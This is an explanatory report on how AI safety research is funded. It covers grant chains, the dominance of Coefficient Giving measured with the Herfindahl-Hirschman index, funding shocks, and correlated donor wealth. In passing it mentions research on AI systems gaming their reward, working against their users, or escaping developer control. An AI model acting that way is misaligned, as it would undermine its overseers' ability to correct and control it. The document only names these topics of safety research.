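# Funding concentration in AI safety research and the effects of funding shocks

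## How AI safety research is paid for

AI safety research is technical and policy research meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It is done by AI companies, nonprofits, universities, government institutes and independent researchers. Outside the companies, a small number of wealthy donors pay for much of it through grants. A funding shock occurs when money that a recipient was counting on suddenly fails to arrive or arrives late. It can affect a single project, an organisation or the whole field.

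The field goes back to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that highly capable AI systems could threaten human survival. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this concern into research questions, such as how to keep a system from gaming its reward and how people can supervise work too large for them to check. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces that history and stresses the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and that produced several of the field's funders. Research has since moved toward large language models. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), 60% of safety papers in 2025 dealt with robustness, defences, capability control or threat modelling, which broadly means how people might attack or misuse a model and how to contain it.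 Another 33% tried to explain what happens inside models (interpretability), down from 56% in 2020.

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, found work on a wide range of risks and argued against equating AI safety with preventing human extinction. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally of grants up to the end of 2024, leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. Its estimates of yearly academic funding range from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on whose work counts as AI safety, with a best guess of about $1 million.

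Where a safety researcher works doesn't reliably show who funds the work. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fund their safety teams from revenue and investors' money, and governments fund bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research rely heavily on grants. Most of the academic safety groups in the tally probably get their money from funders tied to effective altruism rather than from the state or their universities. One of them, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, received a single philanthropic grant in 2021 worth $11 million over five years. Independent researchers often begin in a mentoring programme such as MATS and then apply to funds that make small grants.

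### From donor to salary

The ultimate donor is the person, company or government whose wealth or revenue the money comes from. A grantmaker is an organisation that chooses which projects receive money, whether or not the money is its own. Several grantmakers can share one ultimate donor, and a grant can pass through several organisations before it reaches the people doing the research.

Money for AI safety can pass through several organisations before it reaches the person it supports. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes largely from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded, give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The staff of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, look for projects and decide which to support. In 2025 they awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, according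 to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. BlueDot in turn makes grants of up to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety full time. These recipients may never have spoken to anyone at Coefficient. BlueDot has raised $71 million in all, so other donors may also be funding their grants.

Money can also pass through more than one grantmaker before it reaches a researcher. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which specialised in small grants, had received $675,000 that year from the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn through another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Such a fund can support individuals directly. The LTFF's *May 2021* report lists a grant of $41,869 for the third and fourth years of one person's doctorate.

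Some grantmakers also give a budget to individuals or smaller funds, called regrantors, who choose the recipients. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes Timaeus, a research organisation that started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four regrantors. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient in 2026.

The money can stop at any of these steps. A donor's fortune may vanish, as happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, or a donor may lose interest in a cause. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from a charity that depends mainly on Coefficient, warns future grantmakers that they "give away other people's money" and that funders may overrule them. Good Ventures has stopped funding some causes that Coefficient had chosen.

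Money can also go unspent because a funder has too few staff to grant it. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, estimated that a new AI grantmaker there would grant more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire this money would usually go unspent for another year. Even an approved grant can come too late for the recipients to accept it. Coefficient once gave initial funding to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab, and one of its staff told 80,000 Hours that a slower decision would probably have lost them, because both had other offers.

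Even a favourable decision does not guarantee payment. On October 3, 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation it had announced three days earlier because its staff objected to public statements by the recipient, a researcher. The researcher kept an earlier, smaller grant that the fund had already paid. In the same funding round, the administrators also declined to process some applications that their own evaluators had recommended.

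An intermediary further down the funding chain may close, as the LTFF did in August 2026, after its recorded grants had dropped from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025. It set aside about $2.8 million for people who had already applied, and planned to distribute most of it through the first round of a new platform, Lightcone Commons. That round was due to produce recommendations around October 23. By November 1 Lightcone Commons had published no results, although at least one recipient had announced its grant. Applicants had to wait on a second organisation's timetable, though they might still receive funding.

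The last step is the employer, which may have to dismiss people if a grantmaker declines to renew its grant. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that a grantee had been warned about poor performance but was still shocked when the grant was not renewed. After FTX's bankruptcy, some recipients also faced a clawback, a legal demand to return money they had already received.

### What a grant promises

A commitment is money that a funder has promised but not yet paid. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes but had paid out just under $200 million, according to press coverage that Manifund cites. The period a commitment covers may also be uncertain. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million to a new AI safety fund over "three to seven years", which could mean anywhere from about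 €7 million to €17 million a year. Grant databases can also distort yearly totals, because they often record the full value of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded. CHAI's $11 million grant, for example, is listed under 2021, though it was meant to last five years.

General support, such as BlueDot's $25.6 million, is a grant that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. A restricted grant pays for one project, and a grantmaker can attach other conditions, such as a milestone the team must reach to receive more money. The distinction matters most in a crisis, when an organisation with general support can move money to whichever salary or bill comes due, while one with restricted grants may have plenty of money in the bank and still be unable to keep a particular researcher.

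Grants in the field vary widely in length. BlueDot's grants for new projects run for six to twelve months. A 2026 call for research on how AI agents interact, from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others, offered funding for one to two years. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has offered five-year doctoral fellowships, and its *PhD Fellows* page lists an annual stipend of $40,000. A short grant may still be one of many from the same funder. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022), which drew on nearly a million grants to and from American nonprofits involved in science, found that government grants tend to run for fixed terms, while relationships between philanthropists and recipients become more entrenched over time. Such relationships give recipients some protection against an abrupt end to funding, but they depend on the funder's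 habit rather than on a contract the recipient could enforce.

Runway is how long an organisation can keep paying its costs from reserves and remaining income if it secures no new funding. It equals the reserves divided by the monthly gap between costs and continuing income. A nonprofit with $1.2 million in reserves and costs of $200,000 a month has six months of runway if all its income stops, or a year if a funder continues to cover half its costs. Restricted money counts only as far as its terms allow the organisation to spend it.

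### The 2015 grants programme and the growth that followed

Elon Musk was the principal donor to the field's first large grants programme, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced in January 2015 after he had pledged $10 million. That July, FLI selected 37 research teams to share about $7 million (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy entered the field by contributing $1,186,000 of that sum.

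Open Philanthropy later reviewed the results in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (Coefficient Giving, 2017). It judged that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without its money, though FLI might have saved some of them by cutting other grants. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than the reviewers expected a single graduate student to cost. The teams had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers by the time of the review. The reviewers also found that FLI, because of how its own funding was arranged, issued three-year awards as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan, hire and get their universities' approval.

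Musk's pledge paid for one more round of grants, in 2018. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million and ten of them shared $2 million. The programme then faded, and FLI's spending fell from $3.0 million in 2018 to $1.3 million in 2019 and $0.47 million in 2020, according to its tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* entry. FLI had net assets of $1.24 million at the end of 2018, about five months of spending at that year's rate, and $2.36 million at the end of 2020, about five years of spending at the 2020 rate. A grantmaker can make its reserves last longer by making fewer grants, but this doesn't help researchers seeking funding.

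*FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced FLI's next programme, $25 million in grants over several years, funded by a new donor, the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin. The Musk Foundation gave FLI another $4 million that year, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022), but Buterin became by far its largest donor. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) listed the first recipients of the new research grants, eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher, four years after the 2018 awards. In 2026 FLI paused the doctoral fellowship while it reassessed the scheme.

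The field kept growing through that gap, most likely because a larger donor, Open Philanthropy, had already begun funding it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk one of its top priorities and gave $5.5 million to launch CHAI. Estimates of yearly spending on AI safety rose from about $9 million in 2017 to about $40 million in 2019, though the two estimates used different methods. The FTX Future Fund added roughly $32 million between February and August 2022, before its parent company went bankrupt that November.

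The largest expansion came later, with Coefficient giving more than $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and, according to 80,000 Hours, planning to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund describes the $1 billion as a budget for catastrophic risks in general, so the part for AI may be smaller.

### The main grantmakers of 2026

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder, and Tuna and Moskovitz remain its main source of money. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in 2017. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* says it worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. It has since sought other donors and reported directing more than $100 million from them across all causes in 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

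The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises rounds in which part-time evaluators recommend grants. Tallinn was its main funder from its start in 2019. Moskovitz joined him for the main round of 2026 and covered $29 million of the $63 million recommended.

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and also runs pooled funds. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, supports work on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. It also invests for profit and does not seek donations. Manifund lists Macroscopic's four founders but no ultimate donor. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain with a sister foundation in Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

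The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends on the company's value. It has no application process for AI safety funding and, as of November 1, 2026, had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, fund Schmidt Sciences, which gives mainly to academic researchers.

Smaller funds serve people whom the large grantmakers reach slowly or not at all. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the median AI safety grant as about $257,000 from Open Philanthropy and $25,000 from the LTFF. Manifund runs a public website where donors and regrantors choose which posted projects to fund. BlueDot Impact, funded partly by Coefficient, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million in total by November 2026. The Transformative AI Fund succeeded the LTFF in August 2026 with about $0.9 million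 of the LTFF's money and is now raising more. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, lets several funders share one panel of evaluators. It expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, whose funders include Tallinn and Moskovitz.

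## How concentrated the funding is

Manifund compiles the two fullest public records of who pays for AI safety research outside AI companies: Trace, a database of individual grants, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which gives yearly totals for each grantmaker. At its launch in August 2026, Trace covered $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders, according to *Announcing Trace*. By November 1, Manifund had extended it to $3.5 billion, over 4,900 grants and over 800 funders. The number of funders is a poor measure of concentration, because someone who once gave $5,000 counts as much as Coefficient. A better measure has to weight funders by how much they give, but the records of those amounts have gaps.

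### Gaps in the records

Trace draws on 23 sources, including the archived website of the FTX Future Fund and the grant lists of the UK AI Security Institute. AI software assigns most of the cause labels on grants, and Manifund warns that these labels may be wrong. The database also includes many animal welfare grants because they were in Coefficient's records. When a funder doesn't report its donations, Manifund's staff enter their best guess as a record. For example, they estimate that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a pooled fund for urgent projects, has given $47 million since 2023, but they can itemise only 9% of that.

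Coefficient's published list of grants is updated late and has large omissions. It lacks the $160 million grant to Resolution, a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. By mid-October 2026, the two relevant funds on the list had $287 million in grants for the year, but Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $352 million in AI commitments for August alone. Totals for past years also change. In late September 2026, one fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, a drop larger than Schmidt Sciences' total giving to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient had apparently re-dated or reclassified some grants.

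The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations before the money is paid. In the first half of October, it cut the recommended total for its 2026 main round from $64.58 million to $63.13 million and warned of further changes. Its three smaller rounds, worth an estimated $6–12 million together, had produced no results by November.

American nonprofits also report their income and costs to the tax authorities each year on Form 990. These filings are the best evidence of what an organisation received, but they are published late. The latest available for Redwood covers 2024, before the largest grants. The public figures combine all contributions into one sum without naming the donors. Foundations name their recipients in their own filings, so a researcher can often trace a grant there, unless the donor gave through an intermediary.

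The Bulletin fills many of these gaps with estimates, and it counts some money twice. It counts Coefficient's grant to BlueDot, then counts again the part that BlueDot passes on. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's website, so the Bulletin counts them under both funders. Manifund judges that the overlap doesn't change the overall picture. That seems right for 2025, since removing AISTOF's grants from Manifund's total would lower the field's total by 0.3%.

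### Shares by grantmaker

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by adding up the squares of all the funders' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first funder's share of the total, s₂ the second's, and so on. The HHI runs from near 0, for many equal funders, to 1, for a single funder. The effective number of funders is 1 divided by the HHI, which is the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same HHI. If two funders each give half, the HHI is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the effective number is 2. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the HHI is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the effective number falls to 1.2.

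The table below uses the Bulletin's figures as of November 1, 2026, with the shares worked out from them.

| Grantmaker | 2025 ($ million) | Share | 2026, expected ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
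| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AISTOF | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
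| **Total** | **566** | | **1,852** | |

The HHI for 2025 is 0.54, or about 1.85 effective funders. Coefficient alone accounts for 0.52 of the 0.54. Even if the other $157 million had come from thousands of tiny donors, the effective number would have been only 1.92. Small funders missing from the table therefore matter little unless their combined giving was large. Coefficient's share for 2025 would fall below half only if unlisted grants exceeded $250 million. The Future of Life Institute, one of the larger grantmakers that the table omits, gave $7.08 million.

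A narrower definition of AI safety lowers the measured concentration only slightly. The $409 million combines Coefficient's fund for AI ($324.3 million) with its fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks ($85.0 million), some of which may have little to do with AI. Coefficient's own figure for technical AI safety, security, and training or recruiting people for the field is $351 million. With that figure, Coefficient's share is 69%, the HHI is 0.50 and there are 2.0 effective funders.

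Nearly all the figures for 2026 are forecasts. They give an HHI of 0.33 and 3.0 effective funders, which would be a marked improvement. Coefficient Giving at first expected its $1 billion to cover biosecurity as well as AI. By September it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone, and had separately given more than $150 million to biosecurity. Under the original plan, subtracting $150 million for biosecurity would leave Coefficient with $850 million against $852 million for all other funders, a share of just under half.

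The other large forecasts are less certain. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate. The foundation itself said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under its AI resilience programme, which also covers biological and cyber threats. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its causes, including animal welfare. Astralis had raised about $60 million of its $100 million by August. If the OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million, Astralis stops at $60 million, and Longview and Macroscopic repeat their 2025 totals, Coefficient's share rises to 67% and the effective number of funders drops to 2.1. Most of the apparent fall in concentration depends on these four grantmakers giving as much as forecast.

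Coefficient's billion also includes multi-year grants, so part of it will pay salaries in 2027 and 2028.

### Shares by ultimate donor

Grouping the money by ultimate donor makes little difference for 2025. Tallinn was the only funder of that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and Coefficient's money came mostly from Tuna and Moskovitz. The amount from other donors is harder to establish. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025 and more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors had given more than $100 million in 2024, so they must have supplied at least about $200 million in 2025, or around a fifth of the total. If the AI grants in the table had the same mix, the couple's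 share of the field's money would have been closer to 58% than 72%. That estimate is probably too low, because Coefficient mostly advises outside donors on gifts they make themselves, and many of those gifts may not be on its list.

The 2026 funding is easier to attribute. Luke Muehlhauser, the managing director quoted earlier, wrote in May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone. Money from the dozens of other donors it advises would be additional. The couple behind Good Ventures therefore plausibly accounts for all of Coefficient's row in the table.

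Moskovitz also supplied $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and Tallinn supplied $34.10 million. When Lightcone Commons launched, it tentatively listed about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn for its first round, conditional on others giving as much. Attributing these sums to their donors raises the share of Tuna and Moskovitz to about 56%, with an HHI of 0.35 and 2.9 effective donors. The change is small because both rounds are small compared with Coefficient's budget.

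An organisation that applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for a second source of income may still depend on Moskovitz's fortune, which funds Coefficient and supplied 46% of the round. The fund has different evaluators, though, so a project that Coefficient has turned down may still receive Moskovitz's money through it. Counting by grantmaker shows how far the field depends on one staff's judgement, while counting by donor shows how far it depends on one fortune. Neither count accounts for donors with separate fortunes who hold shares in the same companies.

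Treating the pooled funds Longview, Astralis and AISTOF as single donors, on the other hand, slightly overstates concentration. Splitting all three into very small donors would lower the 2026 HHI by no more than 0.015.

### Adding companies and governments

The Bulletin's table leaves out the safety teams at AI companies and most government spending. The most recent year with estimates for both is 2024. In the tally of grants up to the end of that year, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, accounted for $63.6 million of the $111.2 million total. The total also included $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, $9.9 million in research grants from OpenAI and $3 million from the AI Safety Fund, which several AI companies had set up.

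The same tally includes an estimated combined cost of $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million, for the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller British company. This was calculated by multiplying the number of safety staff by average pay, then doubling the result to cover overheads. The calculation here splits the $32 million equally among the four companies. It also assumes $20 million a year from the British government, because the government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in 2023 without a clear period.

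| Funders counted, 2024 | Total ($ million) | Open Philanthropy's share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grantmakers | 88 | 72% | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Also grants from the US government and AI companies | 111 | 57% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Also safety teams at four companies | 143 | 44% | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| Also the British taskforce | 163 | 39% | 0.19 | 5.2 |

The field appears less concentrated under wider definitions, and the effective number of funders nearly triples from the first row to the last. Because the company estimate is uncertain, the third row's share could be anywhere between 38% and 49%. The company estimate is probably too low, because doubling staff pay is unlikely to cover what companies spend on computing.

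No comparable estimate exists for 2026, but the table of grantmakers shows how much companies and governments would have to spend to lower Coefficient's expected share substantially. About $150 million would bring it below half, and about $2.1 billion would bring it down to a quarter. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, a third of the $150 million, though computing power can't be used to pay salaries.

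The wider count better indicates how much safety research would continue if Coefficient stopped giving. The narrow count is more relevant to an independent nonprofit, which can't apply for the money Anthropic spends on salaries, even if some of the nonprofit's staff could find jobs there.

Some of the funding credited to governments and companies also comes from the same philanthropists. Open Philanthropy paid $5 million of the $20 million the National Science Foundation announced for AI safety in 2023 and 2024. Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences contributed to the companies' AI Safety Fund, which totals over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The British government's Alignment Project has made 60 awards from a pool of £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project's backers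 include Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Earlier years and lifetime totals

Coefficient's lead over the second-largest philanthropic funder has widened quickly. By the tally's estimates, Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy) spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $30 million. The estimates for 2024 were $63.6 million and $13.2 million, respectively.

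Coefficient now reports giving $168 million in 2024, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's chart shows $41 million across all its causes. Both figures are much higher than the tally's. The tally used a narrow definition of AI safety, and both grantmakers may have added grants after its last revision. By the grantmakers' own figures, Coefficient gave about four times as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and ten times as much in 2025. The ratio is likely to be about 16 in 2026, even with Moskovitz paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. The fund also grew over those years, but far more slowly than Coefficient.

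Critics of the field usually cite total funding to date. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, had blamed public distrust of AI on a campaign by wealthy donors and cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. Weiss-Blatt attributed more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. In her October 2026 map, she raised the total to $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient.

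That percentage is almost the same as Coefficient's 72% for 2025, but the two measure different things. Hers must cover many years, since even the optimistic forecasts for 2026 come to only $1.85 billion. It must also include grants that the tally's definition of AI safety excludes, because her figures imply that Coefficient had given about $2.04 billion. The tally's roughly $336 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy since 2017, Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025, and a full $1 billion for 2026 add up to only about $1.86 billion, even though two months of 2026 remained when the map appeared.

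Weiss-Blatt's broad count suits her argument about the common funding behind hundreds of groups, many of which campaign for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. It is less useful for judging how vulnerable research is, because it mixes laboratories with campaigns and its lifetime total includes donors who can no longer give, such as Bankman-Fried. Still, her main finding about Coefficient agrees with the narrower data, and Coefficient accepts it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that Coefficient and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asks other donors to correct Coefficient's blind spots.

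### The largest grants and the organisations that receive them

Coefficient has recently moved towards very large grants. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on mathematically rigorous ways of aligning AI. That is more than the $157 million that all the other grantmakers in the table combined gave in 2025. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions, and approved the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation.

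Resolution probably depends on Coefficient for nearly all its income. Its staff wrote in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that they expect to need more money later. Timaeus started on small grants from several regrantors, then took on the same dependence when it merged into Resolution.

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, is in a similar position. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described it as relying on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. A few days later, Coefficient put its support at more than $70 million over two years. The two figures may refer to the same support, since $70 million over two years is $35 million a year. If Redwood raised another $4 million a year elsewhere, Coefficient would still supply about 90% of its income.

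Redwood's tax filings, in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, show how uneven such income can be. Redwood received $13.9 million in contributions in 2021, $12.0 million in 2022 and $9.4 million in 2023, but only $9,659 in 2024. Its spending fell from $12.6 million in 2023 to $2.9 million in 2024, almost all of it paid from reserves. The fall in spending may overstate any cut in research, because Redwood had previously also employed people to run Constellation, a shared office. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of $6.5 million, enough for more than two years at that year's rate of spending. At $35 million a year, the same reserves would last a little over two months. A large grant can therefore shorten the time an organisation could operate on its reserves, if its costs grow faster than its reserves do.

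Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, which is probably the first yearly payment because it is almost exactly a third of the renewal. Two smaller grants bring Coefficient's 2026 total to $26.1 million. Coefficient would be a minority funder that year only if Epoch raised more than that from everyone else.

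BlueDot depends less on Coefficient, whose $25.6 million grant is 36% of the $71 million BlueDot has raised in total. The real share is higher by an uncertain amount, because Coefficient has since given BlueDot more money to take over a programme for people changing careers.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It named five principal supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but didn't publish how much each had promised. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists four for 2025, worth $15.4 million in total. Good Ventures gave $676,180, or 4%. Another $14.4 million, or 94%, came through the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that holds accounts for donors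 and makes grants on their advice. The filings don't identify who advised that grant. If it was Tuna and Moskovitz, their share of the recorded money was 98% rather than 4%. FAR.AI may well have as many funders as it describes, but these records don't show whether one of them dominates.

METR, which tests whether AI systems could escape their developers' control, has the broadest support of the six. Its largest early backing came through the Audacious Project, an initiative of the conference organisation TED that brings donors together to fund large projects. The initiative raised about $38 million for work by METR and the think tank RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's 2024 revenue was $13.6 million, nearly all from contributions, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. No single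 source provided half or more of its revenue, according to an AI-written summary in Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*.

METR names more than a dozen supporters on its website, and Coefficient is not among them. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies let it use their models for free. Some of its supporters, including Longview, Astralis and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also fund other AI safety organizations.

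Few organisations could follow METR's example at the field's present size. Coefficient's staff report that many of their top grantees want only a minority of their funding from any single source. For such a grantee, each extra dollar from another funder lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures. But Muehlhauser notes that money from other funders is scarcer than Coefficient's, which is one reason organisations that Coefficient rates highly can still have gaps in their budgets. If every recipient in 2025 had limited Coefficient to half of its grant income, Coefficient could have given only $157 million, as much as all the other grantmakers in the table gave, and would have had to hold back about $250 million. As long as one grantmaker supplies most of the money, each organisation that limits that grantmaker's share of its funding leaves the others, on average, more dependent on that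 grantmaker.

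## Why separate funders can lose money at the same time

The forecasts for 2026 imply about three effective funders, up from fewer than two in 2025. That measure doesn't reflect where each funder's wealth is invested. If three donors all hold shares in the same few companies, a fall in those share prices can shrink all three fortunes at once, and a nonprofit that has divided its income among them gains little protection.

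### How correlation weakens diversification

The standard deviation of a funder's giving is a rough measure of how far it strays from the expected amount in a typical year. Its square is the variance. For two funders giving X and Y, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the variance of the total is

Var(X + Y) = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

Here ρ is the correlation between them, which is 0 if their giving is unrelated and 1 if it moves in lockstep.

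Suppose two funders each expect to give $100 million a year, with a standard deviation of 40%, or $40 million. If their giving is independent, the variance of the total is 1,600 + 1,600 = 3,200, so its standard deviation is about $57 million, or 28% of the expected $200 million. If their giving has a correlation of 0.9, the covariance term adds 2,880 to the variance, and the standard deviation rises to $78 million, or 39%. A single funder giving the whole $200 million would have a standard deviation of 40%, so at that correlation, splitting the money between two funders removes almost none of the risk.

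Adding funders barely reduces the variation in total funding if their giving is highly correlated. For n equal funders, the standard deviation of the total, as a share of expected giving, is σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n), where σ is the same measure for a single funder and ρ is the correlation between any two. If σ is 40%, having a hundred funders would bring it down to 4% if they were independent, but only to 38% if their correlation were 0.9.

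Correlation also makes it more likely that funders have a very bad year at the same time. If giving follows a normal distribution, each of the two funders has a 16% chance of falling short by 40% or more in a given year. Both fall that far short in about one year in 40 if their giving is independent, and in about one year in nine if the correlation is 0.9.

The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption. The real correlation is hard to estimate because donors can keep their grants steady, at least for a while, as their wealth rises or falls. The best available evidence is which assets the donors hold.

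### What the main donors own

Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away so far, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, now Meta, and later Asana, a software company. Both companies are publicly traded. His shares in them are weak evidence of where the couple's money is now, because the couple has been free to sell Facebook shares for more than a decade.

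Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (the nonprofit now called Macroscopic) also took part in Anthropic's first funding round, which Tallinn led in 2021. Any of them may have sold since. Bass (2026), a hostile critic who was calling for a congressional investigation of Anthropic, claimed in September that the couple's foundation held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and that this was most of its portfolio. The claim is unconfirmed. If it is right, an 80% fall in Anthropic's value would erase at least 40% of the portfolio. The loss, about $6.2 billion, would equal roughly three years of Coefficient's giving across all causes at the 2026 rate of $2 billion a year.

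A Coefficient policy limits new exposure of this kind. According to Manifund, Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures will by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The policy appears to cover investments made as part of Coefficient's philanthropic work, so it doesn't show whether the couple or their foundation holds an older stake in Anthropic.

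Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was among the first investors in Anthropic, according to the June 2026 news story *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. For 2023, he also committed to grants worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency Ether, which came to about $23.8 million, and he gave more. It is uncertain how much Anthropic stock and cryptocurrency he still owns, but the pledge shows how directly an asset's price can set a donor's minimum giving.

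The OpenAI Foundation's exposure is the clearest. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff 2026) valued its 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. In October, OpenAI reportedly lowered its proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion (Ishtiaque 2026, *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss*). If the foundation still owned 26%, that revision reduced the value of its stake by about $39 billion.

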